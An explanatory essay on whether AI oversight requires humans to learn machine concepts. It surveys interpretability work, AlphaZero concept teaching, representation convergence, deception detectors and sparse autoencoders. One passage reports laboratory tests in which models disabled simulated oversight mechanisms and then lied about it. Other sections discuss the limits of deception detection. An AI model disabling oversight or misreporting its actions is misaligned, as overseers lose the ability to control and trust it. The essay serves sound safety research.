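# Whether AI safety requires a shared human-machine vocabulary

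## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI safety researchers disagree about how much of an AI model's internal reasoning humans must understand to control it. Models learn from data, and they may learn concepts that no human language has words for. Some researchers argue that people must learn these concepts, and coin words for them, before they can understand and control the models. Others hold that an overseer can test for a few dangerous properties, such as deception, without putting the rest of what the model has learned into human terms.

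Suppose an engineer supervises a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The model manages a company's servers and must pass risky requests to a human for approval. The engineer records the numbers the model computes internally and notices a recurring pattern. It is strong for a password reset, a request to delete old logs and a complaint about a slow printer, but absent for hundreds of requests that look much the same to her. Suppressing the pattern changes which requests the model passes to humans, yet no word she knows covers the cases where it appears. To keep the system safe, must she work out what the pattern means, or is it enough to check that the model is not deceiving anyone?

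The case is invented, but Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that something like it could arise. They distinguish identifying a pattern (locating it, manipulating it and measuring its effects) from interpreting it (saying in human terms what distinction it represents). Researchers might identify a pattern that they cannot interpret. They consider it an open empirical question whether any trained model contains such patterns.

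### Basic terms

The numbers the engineer recorded are activations. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns each input into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it reaches an output. Activations are the intermediate lists. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, describes them as a jumble of tens of thousands of numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them all, but it is hard to say what they stand for. The field that works on this is called interpretability.

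Oversight means checking what an AI system does or computes, to notice and stop dangerous behaviour. Much of it consists of reading outputs, which can mislead overseers if they are false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in laboratory tests, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about it. Such results are one reason to examine a model's activations as well.

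A concept is a way of grouping situations that a person or model uses to judge, predict or act. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept as a unit of knowledge that must help with some task and contain nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that concept to recognise birds. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine concept more loosely, as any property whose value some function of the machine determines for every input. This definition includes "the machine refuses to answer", which everybody understands, and also "neuron 1383 fires", where a neuron is one of the network's small computing units.

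Under the looser of these definitions, machines almost trivially have concepts that humans lack, because a large network has a great many neurons and nobody has a word for what most of them respond to. The stricter definition requires evidence that the grouping is useful to the model. In this stricter sense, an alien concept is one that a model uses and humans do not yet have, whether or not they could learn it.

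Two existing ways of looking inside a model come up throughout the dispute. The first is a label-based probe, a small classifier that predicts human-supplied labels from the model's activations. To build one for true and false statements, for example, a researcher labels a set of statements as true or false, runs them through the model and records the activations. She then fits a simple rule, typically a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For a list of activations *a*, the probe computes *w · a + b* and classifies the statement as true when the result exceeds zero. She chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probe's output matches her labels as often as possible. Because she supplies the labels, she can only build a probe for something she already knows how to label.

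Complete reverse engineering has the far more ambitious goal of breaking down everything a network computes into parts whose functions are known.

### Been Kim's two circles

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explained the problem with a picture in a keynote at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022, and she and her co-authors have used it since. One circle, M, holds the concepts that machines have. Another, H, holds the concepts that humans have. They overlap, which makes three regions:

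- M and H together (M ∩ H) are the concepts both have. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents some familiar human chess concepts.
- H only (H − M) are the concepts people have and machines lack. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, puts here a value that people care about and that the machine has no vocabulary to express.
- M only (M − H) are the concepts machines have and people lack. Kim's usual example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found it very strange, and it turned the game.

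According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim used her keynote to call for a language between humans and AI to enlarge the overlap. She expected it to look unlike any human language and to have different versions for different kinds of task. In her ICLR abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, she writes that the language will be imperfect, as all languages are, but useful.

The circles make the boundary between human and machine concepts look sharper than it is. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers at OpenAI found, a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" invites people to assume that it matches the human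 notion. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in systematic ways.

Lacking a word is also different from lacking a concept. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue while English has only one, but English speakers can still see the difference. Kim's favourite example is the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. English has no word for it, but a patient explanation conveys much of its meaning. The label "M only" therefore covers things that are only unnamed, things that people could learn with effort, and perhaps things that no human could grasp. Pierucci and colleagues limit their claim to distinctions with no adequate human concept, and they exclude ideas that people were unlikely to think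 of but understand once they hear them.

### The argument for a shared vocabulary

A shared vocabulary is a set of words that humans and a model use for the same concepts, with a match close enough to rely on. Some argue that AI safety depends on having one.

1. Models use concepts that humans lack.
2. Complete reverse engineering ends in parts that humans cannot use as concepts.
3. Label-based probes find only what humans can already label.
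4. Dangerous reasoning may run on the unlabelled concepts.

Therefore, reliable oversight requires humans to learn those concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say they take premise 1 as a starting point, though they offer examples for it. They support premise 2 by arguing that a useful word leaves out detail so that people can apply it in many settings, and nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table. An exact account of a network would consist of details that specific. Researchers can already give one such account by writing down every arithmetic step the network takes, but nobody regards this as understanding.

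For premise 3, Hewitt and colleagues place probes in the overlap of the two circles, as tools for communicating concepts that people already know. Pierucci and colleagues extend the point to a family of methods that begin with a property chosen by a human. One of these, which Kim helped to develop, starts with pictures that people have labeled "striped", derives a matching direction in the model's activations, and tests whether the model's recognition of zebras is sensitive to it. This method cannot find a category for which nobody collected pictures.

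The safety argument depends mainly on premise 4. Kim said in her 2023 talk that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from the M-only region. Pierucci and colleagues make the more cautious claim that monitoring relies on categories humans can specify, and that these may capture only part of what drives the model.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Under premise 4, dangerous reasoning *may* use unlabelled concepts. That is a reason to think existing tools may miss something, but it does not show how often that would happen. Premises 2 and 3 also rule out only two approaches. The engineer could still raise an alarm whenever her unnamed pattern appears, or block the model from acting while the pattern is active, without learning what it means.

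An audience member asked Kim whether the concepts left over after a round of learning might still include important safety concepts. She replied that M will never equal H, that people will have to choose what to learn, and that parts of M may be impossible for current human intelligence to understand. If dangerous reasoning can use those parts, a shared vocabulary will not make oversight fully reliable, even if it is necessary.

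### The argument for targeted detection

Targeted detection means testing a model for one property chosen in advance, without interpreting the rest of the model. Its defenders can accept that alien concepts exist.

(a) The properties that matter for safety can be specified in human terms.

(b) Models carry readable traces of those properties.

(c) Researchers can validate detectors of those traces.

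Therefore, oversight needs no general translation, meaning no method that would restate any of a model's concepts in terms humans understand.

Deception is the usual example for (a). Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and uses only words a layperson knows. On (b), even Hewitt and colleagues, who are on the vocabulary side, accept that probes have shown some complex concepts to be accessible in a simple way in a network's activations. In at least one case, the evidence is causal. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who found a direction in activation space associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less, and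 adding it made them refuse more. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, though, and a model's deceptive intent might be much harder to locate.

The difficulties begin at step (c). To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who would like detectors to work, argue that the field currently lacks such examples. Telling strategic deception apart from a trained reflex requires claims about what the model believes and wants, and those claims are hard to establish.

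The two arguments conflict on fewer points than their conclusions suggest. A model could plan something harmful using concepts that no human shares and still have to deceive its overseers to carry out the plan. A working deception detector would then catch the model, even if nobody understood the plan. The vocabulary argument succeeds only if some dangers leave no readable trace of any property that people thought to name.

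### What "requires" could mean

The claim that safety requires a shared vocabulary comes in at least three strengths, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The claim could mean that *any useful oversight* requires a shared vocabulary. This reading is very hard to defend, because a single modest detector that worked without one would refute it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that a deception detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk, for example by flagging suspicious cases during safety tests.

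The claim could mean that *highly reliable oversight* requires a shared vocabulary. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) makes "high reliability" a central phrase, and a footnote tentatively suggests that it could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. At that standard, the possibility expressed by "may" in premise 4 becomes a serious concern. A detector that misses one dangerous plan in fifty because the plan uses unlabelled concepts would still be well worth having, but it would fall far short of 99.9%.

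The claim could also mean that overseeing *systems that exceed human ability* requires a shared vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman machines to widen the communication gap, because these machines will do things people do not yet know how to do. This could be true of future systems even if targeted detection is enough for present ones. This reading is also the hardest to test, because experiments on today's models bear on it only indirectly, except in narrow fields such as chess and Go, where machines already play better than anyone.

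### Who holds which position

Kim comes closest to the strong thesis. At the end of her 2023 talk, she argued that people should extend what they know so that they can communicate with machines, and said this "might be the only way". She was discussing interpretability and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, and did not state a separate claim about every form of oversight.

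In their argument about understanding and control, Hewitt and colleagues propose neologisms, new words that would let people refer to machine concepts and let machines take up human ones. They do not explicitly claim that safety is impossible without these words. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, if only in a long and cumbersome way, and rest their case on the value of short words that people can combine. The thesis that safety *requires* a shared vocabulary therefore takes their premises further than they do. It is still worth testing because, if it were true, much current safety work would have the wrong aim.

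Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is the obvious representative of the other side, though an imperfect one. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described his team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards work that it can measure on concrete tasks. But he expects no current research paradigm, including interpretability, to yield highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than humans. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences. The argument from (a) to (c) is therefore also a reconstruction, at least if its conclusion is meant to cover highly reliable oversight.

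Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, places more hope in looking inside models. He has argued in an essay that doing so might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Nanda wrote his post partly in response to that essay. He set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception, and later added a note that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim.

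The camps also share members. Kim, Hewitt and Nanda all co-wrote the 2025 paper on agentic interpretability, an approach in which a model teaches people about itself through conversation. Kim and colleagues recommend it for helping humans learn concepts that may be superhuman, while models remain largely cooperative. For high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model that might be deceptive, they think inspecting the model's internals may work better, since a conversation could miss the behaviour that matters.

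## Whether models have concepts that humans lack

The argument for a shared vocabulary starts from the premise that models use concepts that humans lack. How much follows from this depends on how far out of reach the concepts are, and it helps to separate three grades:

- A *describable* concept has no word yet, but a long enough description in existing words conveys it.
- An *example-taught* concept defeats description, but people can pick it up from worked cases, much as a wine taster learns to recognise a grape.
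- An *unlearnable* concept is one that no human could acquire through any teaching.

Long descriptions would be enough for concepts that can be described in existing words, but no shared vocabulary could include concepts that people can't learn. It is also much harder to show that a concept is unlearnable than that it is learnable, because one successful lesson proves that people can learn it, while a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was poor.

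### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test case because centuries of play have left a record of what humans know, and results show whether an idea works. The overlap between human and machine concepts is large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts outside that overlap.

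AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position as input, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search then plays out many possible continuations, selects the one it rates best and rejects the weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains why one continuation is better than another, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

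To find such a direction, they recorded the activations *z⁺* at each step *t* of the preferred line and the activations *z⁻* at the same step of a weaker line. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

*v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)* for every step *t*.

Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also added weaker lines that branched off a move or two later, since a vector that satisfies more conditions is less likely to do so by chance. The procedure resembles fitting a label-based probe, but AlphaZero's search supplies the labels instead of a human, so it can find concepts that nobody has named.

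The researchers concentrated on two late layers of the network. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through it, and AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied in more independent directions. The count was 8,269 against 7,857 in layer 19 and 6,771 against 6,544 in layer 23. They also restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in training.

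Many of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to a student, an earlier and weaker snapshot of AlphaZero. Before training, the student chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on the concept positions.

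**Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of basic directions, taken first from AlphaZero's games and then from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, so fewer than one candidate in fifty survived both.

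The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter measures whether human games tend to produce a pattern in that network. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely play it because she thinks it is bad. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since any complex new chess concept will relate to general ideas players already have, such as sacrificing material.

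They then recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles of some kind. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles built from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles built from the same concepts. The grandmasters received no descriptions of the concepts and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

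| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. On the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

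Four people are a small sample, and the gain was uneven. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, whatever the individual scores were. If the true standard error were close to that minimum, a gain of 0.85 would still be well above zero. A cruder calculation gives weaker support for a real gain. If studying made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises among ten changes would occur about one time in eighteen.

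A more important limitation is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without studying the concepts in between, or who studied random AlphaZero positions instead. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier puzzles in the second test, or from learning that AlphaZero's answer is usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but think that such experienced players would be less prone to it. They did not run the relevant comparison with the grandmasters, though they had already run it on the student network. In their abstract, they describe the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

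Hewitt and colleagues read the result more confidently, as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". "Learnable" is reasonable, with the caveats above. It is less clear whether the concepts can be described or only taught by example. Schut and colleagues taught by example to avoid writing explanations, and did not test whether a written explanation would have worked as well. They roughly describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. They warn that this description may not capture the concept's full depth, and concede that it is not obvious what the concept's examples have in common. The study provides little evidence about unlearnable concepts, because the researchers selected teachable ones. The discarded 97.6% are not necessarily unlearnable, since a vector that picks up noise would also fail to teach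 a student anything.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known candidate for an alien concept, but it is harder to classify. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals at the time would usually have considered this too high because it lets the opponent secure territory underneath. AlphaGo's developers reported that the part of the system trained to predict human moves assigned a probability of about one in ten thousand to a human playing it.

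Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that humans had not thought of, and write that this concept has yet to be understood. That is possible, but a surprising move can also come from familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not have. AlphaGo searched through many continuations before it moved, so it might have found move 37 by calculating further than any person could, using ideas that a professional would recognise.

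Commentators can explain afterwards what move 37 achieved in that game, but their explanations do not show whether a concept lay behind it either. To show that one did, researchers would need to find the same pattern in other positions and check that it affected what AlphaGo played there. They could then try to teach the concept to people. Until then, move 37 is evidence that a machine can do something people did not expect, and nobody can say which grade of alien concept it illustrates, if any.

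### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provided an earlier case. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake a photograph of a dog for one of a cat. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and many researchers regarded the mistakes as malfunctions. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifiers were responding to patterns that do help predict the label.

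They define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. If there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful when *y · f(x)* is positive on average, so the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly* useful if this still holds when an adversary changes each image in the worst way allowed within a small limit. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is non-robust.

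In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for a photograph, altered the photograph imperceptibly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. They did this to a whole training set, so a person looking through it would see a dog labelled "cat", a ship labelled "frog" and so on. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It chose the right class out of ten for well over half of them. What people could see in the training images was unrelated to the labels, so the classifier must have learned from the invisible alterations.

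This is good evidence that a model can rely on groupings that people do not use, but later work has limited what can be concluded from it. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust features are much less useful outside supervised classification, for example when a model learns by filling in missing parts of images, so they look more like shortcuts for one type of task than general knowledge about cats and dogs. The same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With no time limit, people picked the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance. The difference between what machines and humans respond to is therefore less sharp than the original experiment suggested.

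Non-robust features may be concepts that people can learn, even though nobody can look at a photograph and point them out. People cannot see ultraviolet light either, but they have a good concept of it because they have instruments and a theory. Hewitt and colleagues point to a comparable puzzle in language models, where changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response, and researchers cannot yet explain why. Experiments with new words have also found machine-only synonyms, which are ordinary words that a model treats as equivalent although people do not.

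### The case for convergence

Concepts that humans lack might become rarer as models improve. Early models were crude, and perhaps the world has a structure that any good learner will find. If so, better models would come to divide up the world as people do.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Text and images both reflect the same world, so a language model that has only read about apples and a vision model that has only seen them should come to represent apples in similar ways. The name alludes to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

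Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks pushes models towards similar representations. Many internal representations would work for a model that only has to tell cats from dogs. As the model takes on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them, and large models have the capacity to find one that does. Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world and for a certain family of learners, the similarity between the representations of two events converges to the events' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. The pointwise mutual information of events *a* and *b* is log [*p(a, b)* / (*p(a) p(b)*)], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. On this account, similarity depends on the world's statistics and not on whether the learner learns from text or images. Colour provides some evidence that the convergence extends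 to humans. Huh and colleagues found that the statistics of pixel colours produce a pattern of similarities close to human colour perception and to the pattern that language models recover from text.

To compare two models whose activations have different lengths and meanings, researchers compare the relationships between inputs. If the two models represent fruit alike, "apple" should be about as close to "orange" in the language model as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange in the vision model. Measures of this kind fall into two groups:

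- *Local* measures look at nearest neighbours. For each of *n* captioned pictures, researchers list the *k* pictures closest to it in the vision model and the *k* captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of the two lists that matches.
- *Global* measures compare the complete pattern of similarities among all inputs. The most common is centered kernel alignment, or CKA.

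Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more aligned with vision models, but the agreement was modest. Their local alignment score peaked at about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

#### Corrections and counter-corrections

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the trend could come from how researchers measured it. Larger networks produce longer lists of activations, and CKA rises with the length of the lists relative to the number of inputs, even when the activations are random. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, having more pairs raises the chance of a high score by luck.

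Gröger and colleagues correct the similarity scores by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures. They repeat the entire analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers, and treat a high score from the shuffled runs as the new zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

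Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may remove the global trend because it adjusts a maximum taken over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret. The global evidence was weak even before the correction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original authors reported only a "very weak trend" under CKA, though it considers the overall evidence for convergence overwhelming.

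*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input and did not extend to the computations that lead to an answer. If this holds up, it weakens the hope that convergence will make models safe to oversee, because dangerous reasoning would presumably take place in those later computations.

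A newer paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), points the other way. For each word in a model's vocabulary, its method finds the direction in the activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted on only some of the words. When they took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image, the model named a different object there. This causal evidence is stronger than a similarity score.

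#### What convergence would mean for human concepts

Even complete agreement between models would not settle whether they have concepts that humans lack. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues discuss human brains only briefly. The tests also favour concepts that humans and models share, because researchers use captioned photographs, which people took and described, or words from an existing vocabulary. A model could match every other model on *dog* and *bicycle* and still have thousands of useful groupings that no caption mentions.

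Models may also converge on patterns that people lack. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool another, and Ilyas and colleagues suggested that this happens because both have learned the same non-robust features. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related worry about the Platonic hypothesis, which is that some of the apparent alignment between models might reflect shared spurious correlations rather than a common underlying reality. In that case, the models would share concepts that humans lack.

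The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a more direct argument about humans, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost nothing about them affects someone across the room except a few summary facts, such as the gas's temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world is like this, that these low-dimensional summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that a wide range of minds would learn the same ones.

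In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result that makes part of this precise. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*, but explain them with different hidden variables, *A* and *B*. Suppose further that

1. anyone could work out *A* from *X₁* alone, and also from *X₂* alone, and
2. once *B* is known, *X₁* carries no further information about *X₂*.

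Then *B* determines *A*. If *A* could still vary once *B* was known, *X₁* would reveal its value and so give information about *X₂*, which the second condition rules out. For example, either half of a long series of coin tosses is enough to estimate the coin's bias, so an agent whose variables account for all the dependence between the halves must have the bias somewhere among them, at least approximately. For concepts that meet these conditions, a translation between the two agents is guaranteed to exist.

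The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. AlphaZero and a grandmaster disagree about which moves win, and a superhuman system would be interesting mainly because it predicted better than we do. Even if a translation exists, a person might not be able to carry it out or hold the result in mind. Temperature was a natural summary of a gas long before anyone had a theory of it, so a machine could find natural abstractions that people have not reached yet but would have good prospects of learning. The broader natural abstraction hypothesis therefore counts mostly against *unlearnable* concepts and is compatible with the other two grades.

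### Whether superhuman systems will widen the gap

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman, though they grant that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. They reject the view that scale alone will close it.

There is some evidence that a single network can shift from human concepts to unfamiliar ones in its deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation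 may be that the deeper layers, which have to choose a move, discard information about the centre once they have used it, or store it in a form that the detectors miss. The lower accuracy therefore does not show that these layers contain concepts humans lack.

A system can outperform people without using concepts they lack, and the usual reading of move 37 overlooks this too. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but uses no concept of number that people lack. How much of a future system's advantage will come from new concepts, rather than from speed and memory, is an open empirical question. The AlphaZero study suggests that at least some of it will come from ideas that are new to experts. If that can happen in chess, which people have studied for centuries, it seems likely to happen in younger fields, where human concepts have had less time to settle.

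### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that concepts could differ from ours so completely that nothing in them translates. He was writing about human languages and cultures, against the popular idea that people with different conceptual schemes live in different worlds, but the same question arises for machines.

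Davidson links schemes to languages. Two speakers share a scheme if each can translate what the other says, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. We might call it a language because it organises the world or experience. But organising requires separate things to organise, much as tidying a cupboard means arranging what is in it, and a language that picks out separate things in the world is already a good deal like ours. We might instead call it a language because it fits the facts, which for Davidson means only that its sentences are largely true. He then argues that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. To say what it takes for a German sentence to be true, we have to state the condition in a language we understand. We therefore cannot make sense of a scheme that is largely true yet wholly untranslatable.

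Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time, from the same behaviour, so she can only begin by assuming that they agree about most things. Particular differences can show up against that background, but Davidson argues that no principle can force us to attribute them to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

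AlphaZero fits this picture. Players could recognise its unusual ideas as ideas because they and AlphaZero share the board, the rules and the aim of winning. Davidson's last point also casts doubt on the claim that those ideas were new concepts. A grandmaster who would never give up the queen in the bishop puzzle may lack a concept, or she may have every concept she needs and underestimate what White gets in return. Schut and colleagues conjecture that the difference may lie partly in prior assumptions about which concepts apply in a position and how much they matter. For example, they note that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do.

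Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) disputes Davidson's claim that the idea of a conceptual scheme makes sense only if the scheme is translatable. Nagel imagines a community of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not translate much of what physicists say, but one of them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing there to understand would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why normal adults could not be in the same position relative to some higher intelligence. His example still fits Davidson's allowance for partial difference, because these people and the physicists share many everyday concepts. It suggests that a machine could share most of our concepts and have others that we could never understand.

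Interpretability researchers also have a source of evidence unavailable to Davidson's interpreter, since they can suppress a pattern in a model's activations and observe what changes. But they could not tell from this whether the pattern represents a concept they have yet to learn, one they could never learn, or a familiar one that the network stores in an unfamiliar way.

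## Why complete reverse engineering might not produce understanding

Someone who could take a network apart completely would be better placed than someone who can only suppress a pattern and watch what changes. She could examine every part and its connections, and study the unfamiliar parts for as long as she liked. The second premise of the argument for a shared vocabulary holds that even this would not be enough, because complete reverse engineering ends in parts that humans cannot use as concepts.

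A complete account would describe a network's features, the properties of an input that it represents internally, such as a mention of Texas or the start of a quotation. It would also describe the circuits, the chains of connections through which features switch one another on and off and produce an output. It would have to cover every behaviour, however rare. This coverage makes the goal attractive for safety, because an overseer who could account for everything a model computes could rule out a hidden plan without guessing what the plan was about.

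Individual neurons make poor features because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and they need a way to separate the overlapping concepts before they can trace circuits.

### How sparse autoencoders find features, and how the features get names

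The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to study. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d₁*, *d₂*, *d₃* and so on, each a list of numbers as long as the activations themselves. Given a list of activations *x*, it computes a strength *fᵢ* for every dictionary item, which is zero for nearly all of them, and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum plus a constant *b*:

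*x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over a very large number of inputs:

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of items with fᵢ > 0)*

The squared distance between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, where *λ* sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to use one fewer item. Some versions penalise the sum of the strengths instead of the number of items. The method assumes that a network uses only a few of its concepts on any one input, and that a dictionary that needs only a few items per input will therefore tend to list those concepts.

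This objective does not refer to human understanding, and dictionary items come without names. Another language model usually names them afterwards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the standard procedure in March 2025. The labelling model receives passages that activate an item strongly, others that activate it more weakly, and random ones that do not activate it. It writes an English description of the kind of text that activates the item, then uses that description to predict how strongly each passage in a new set will activate it. The label's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

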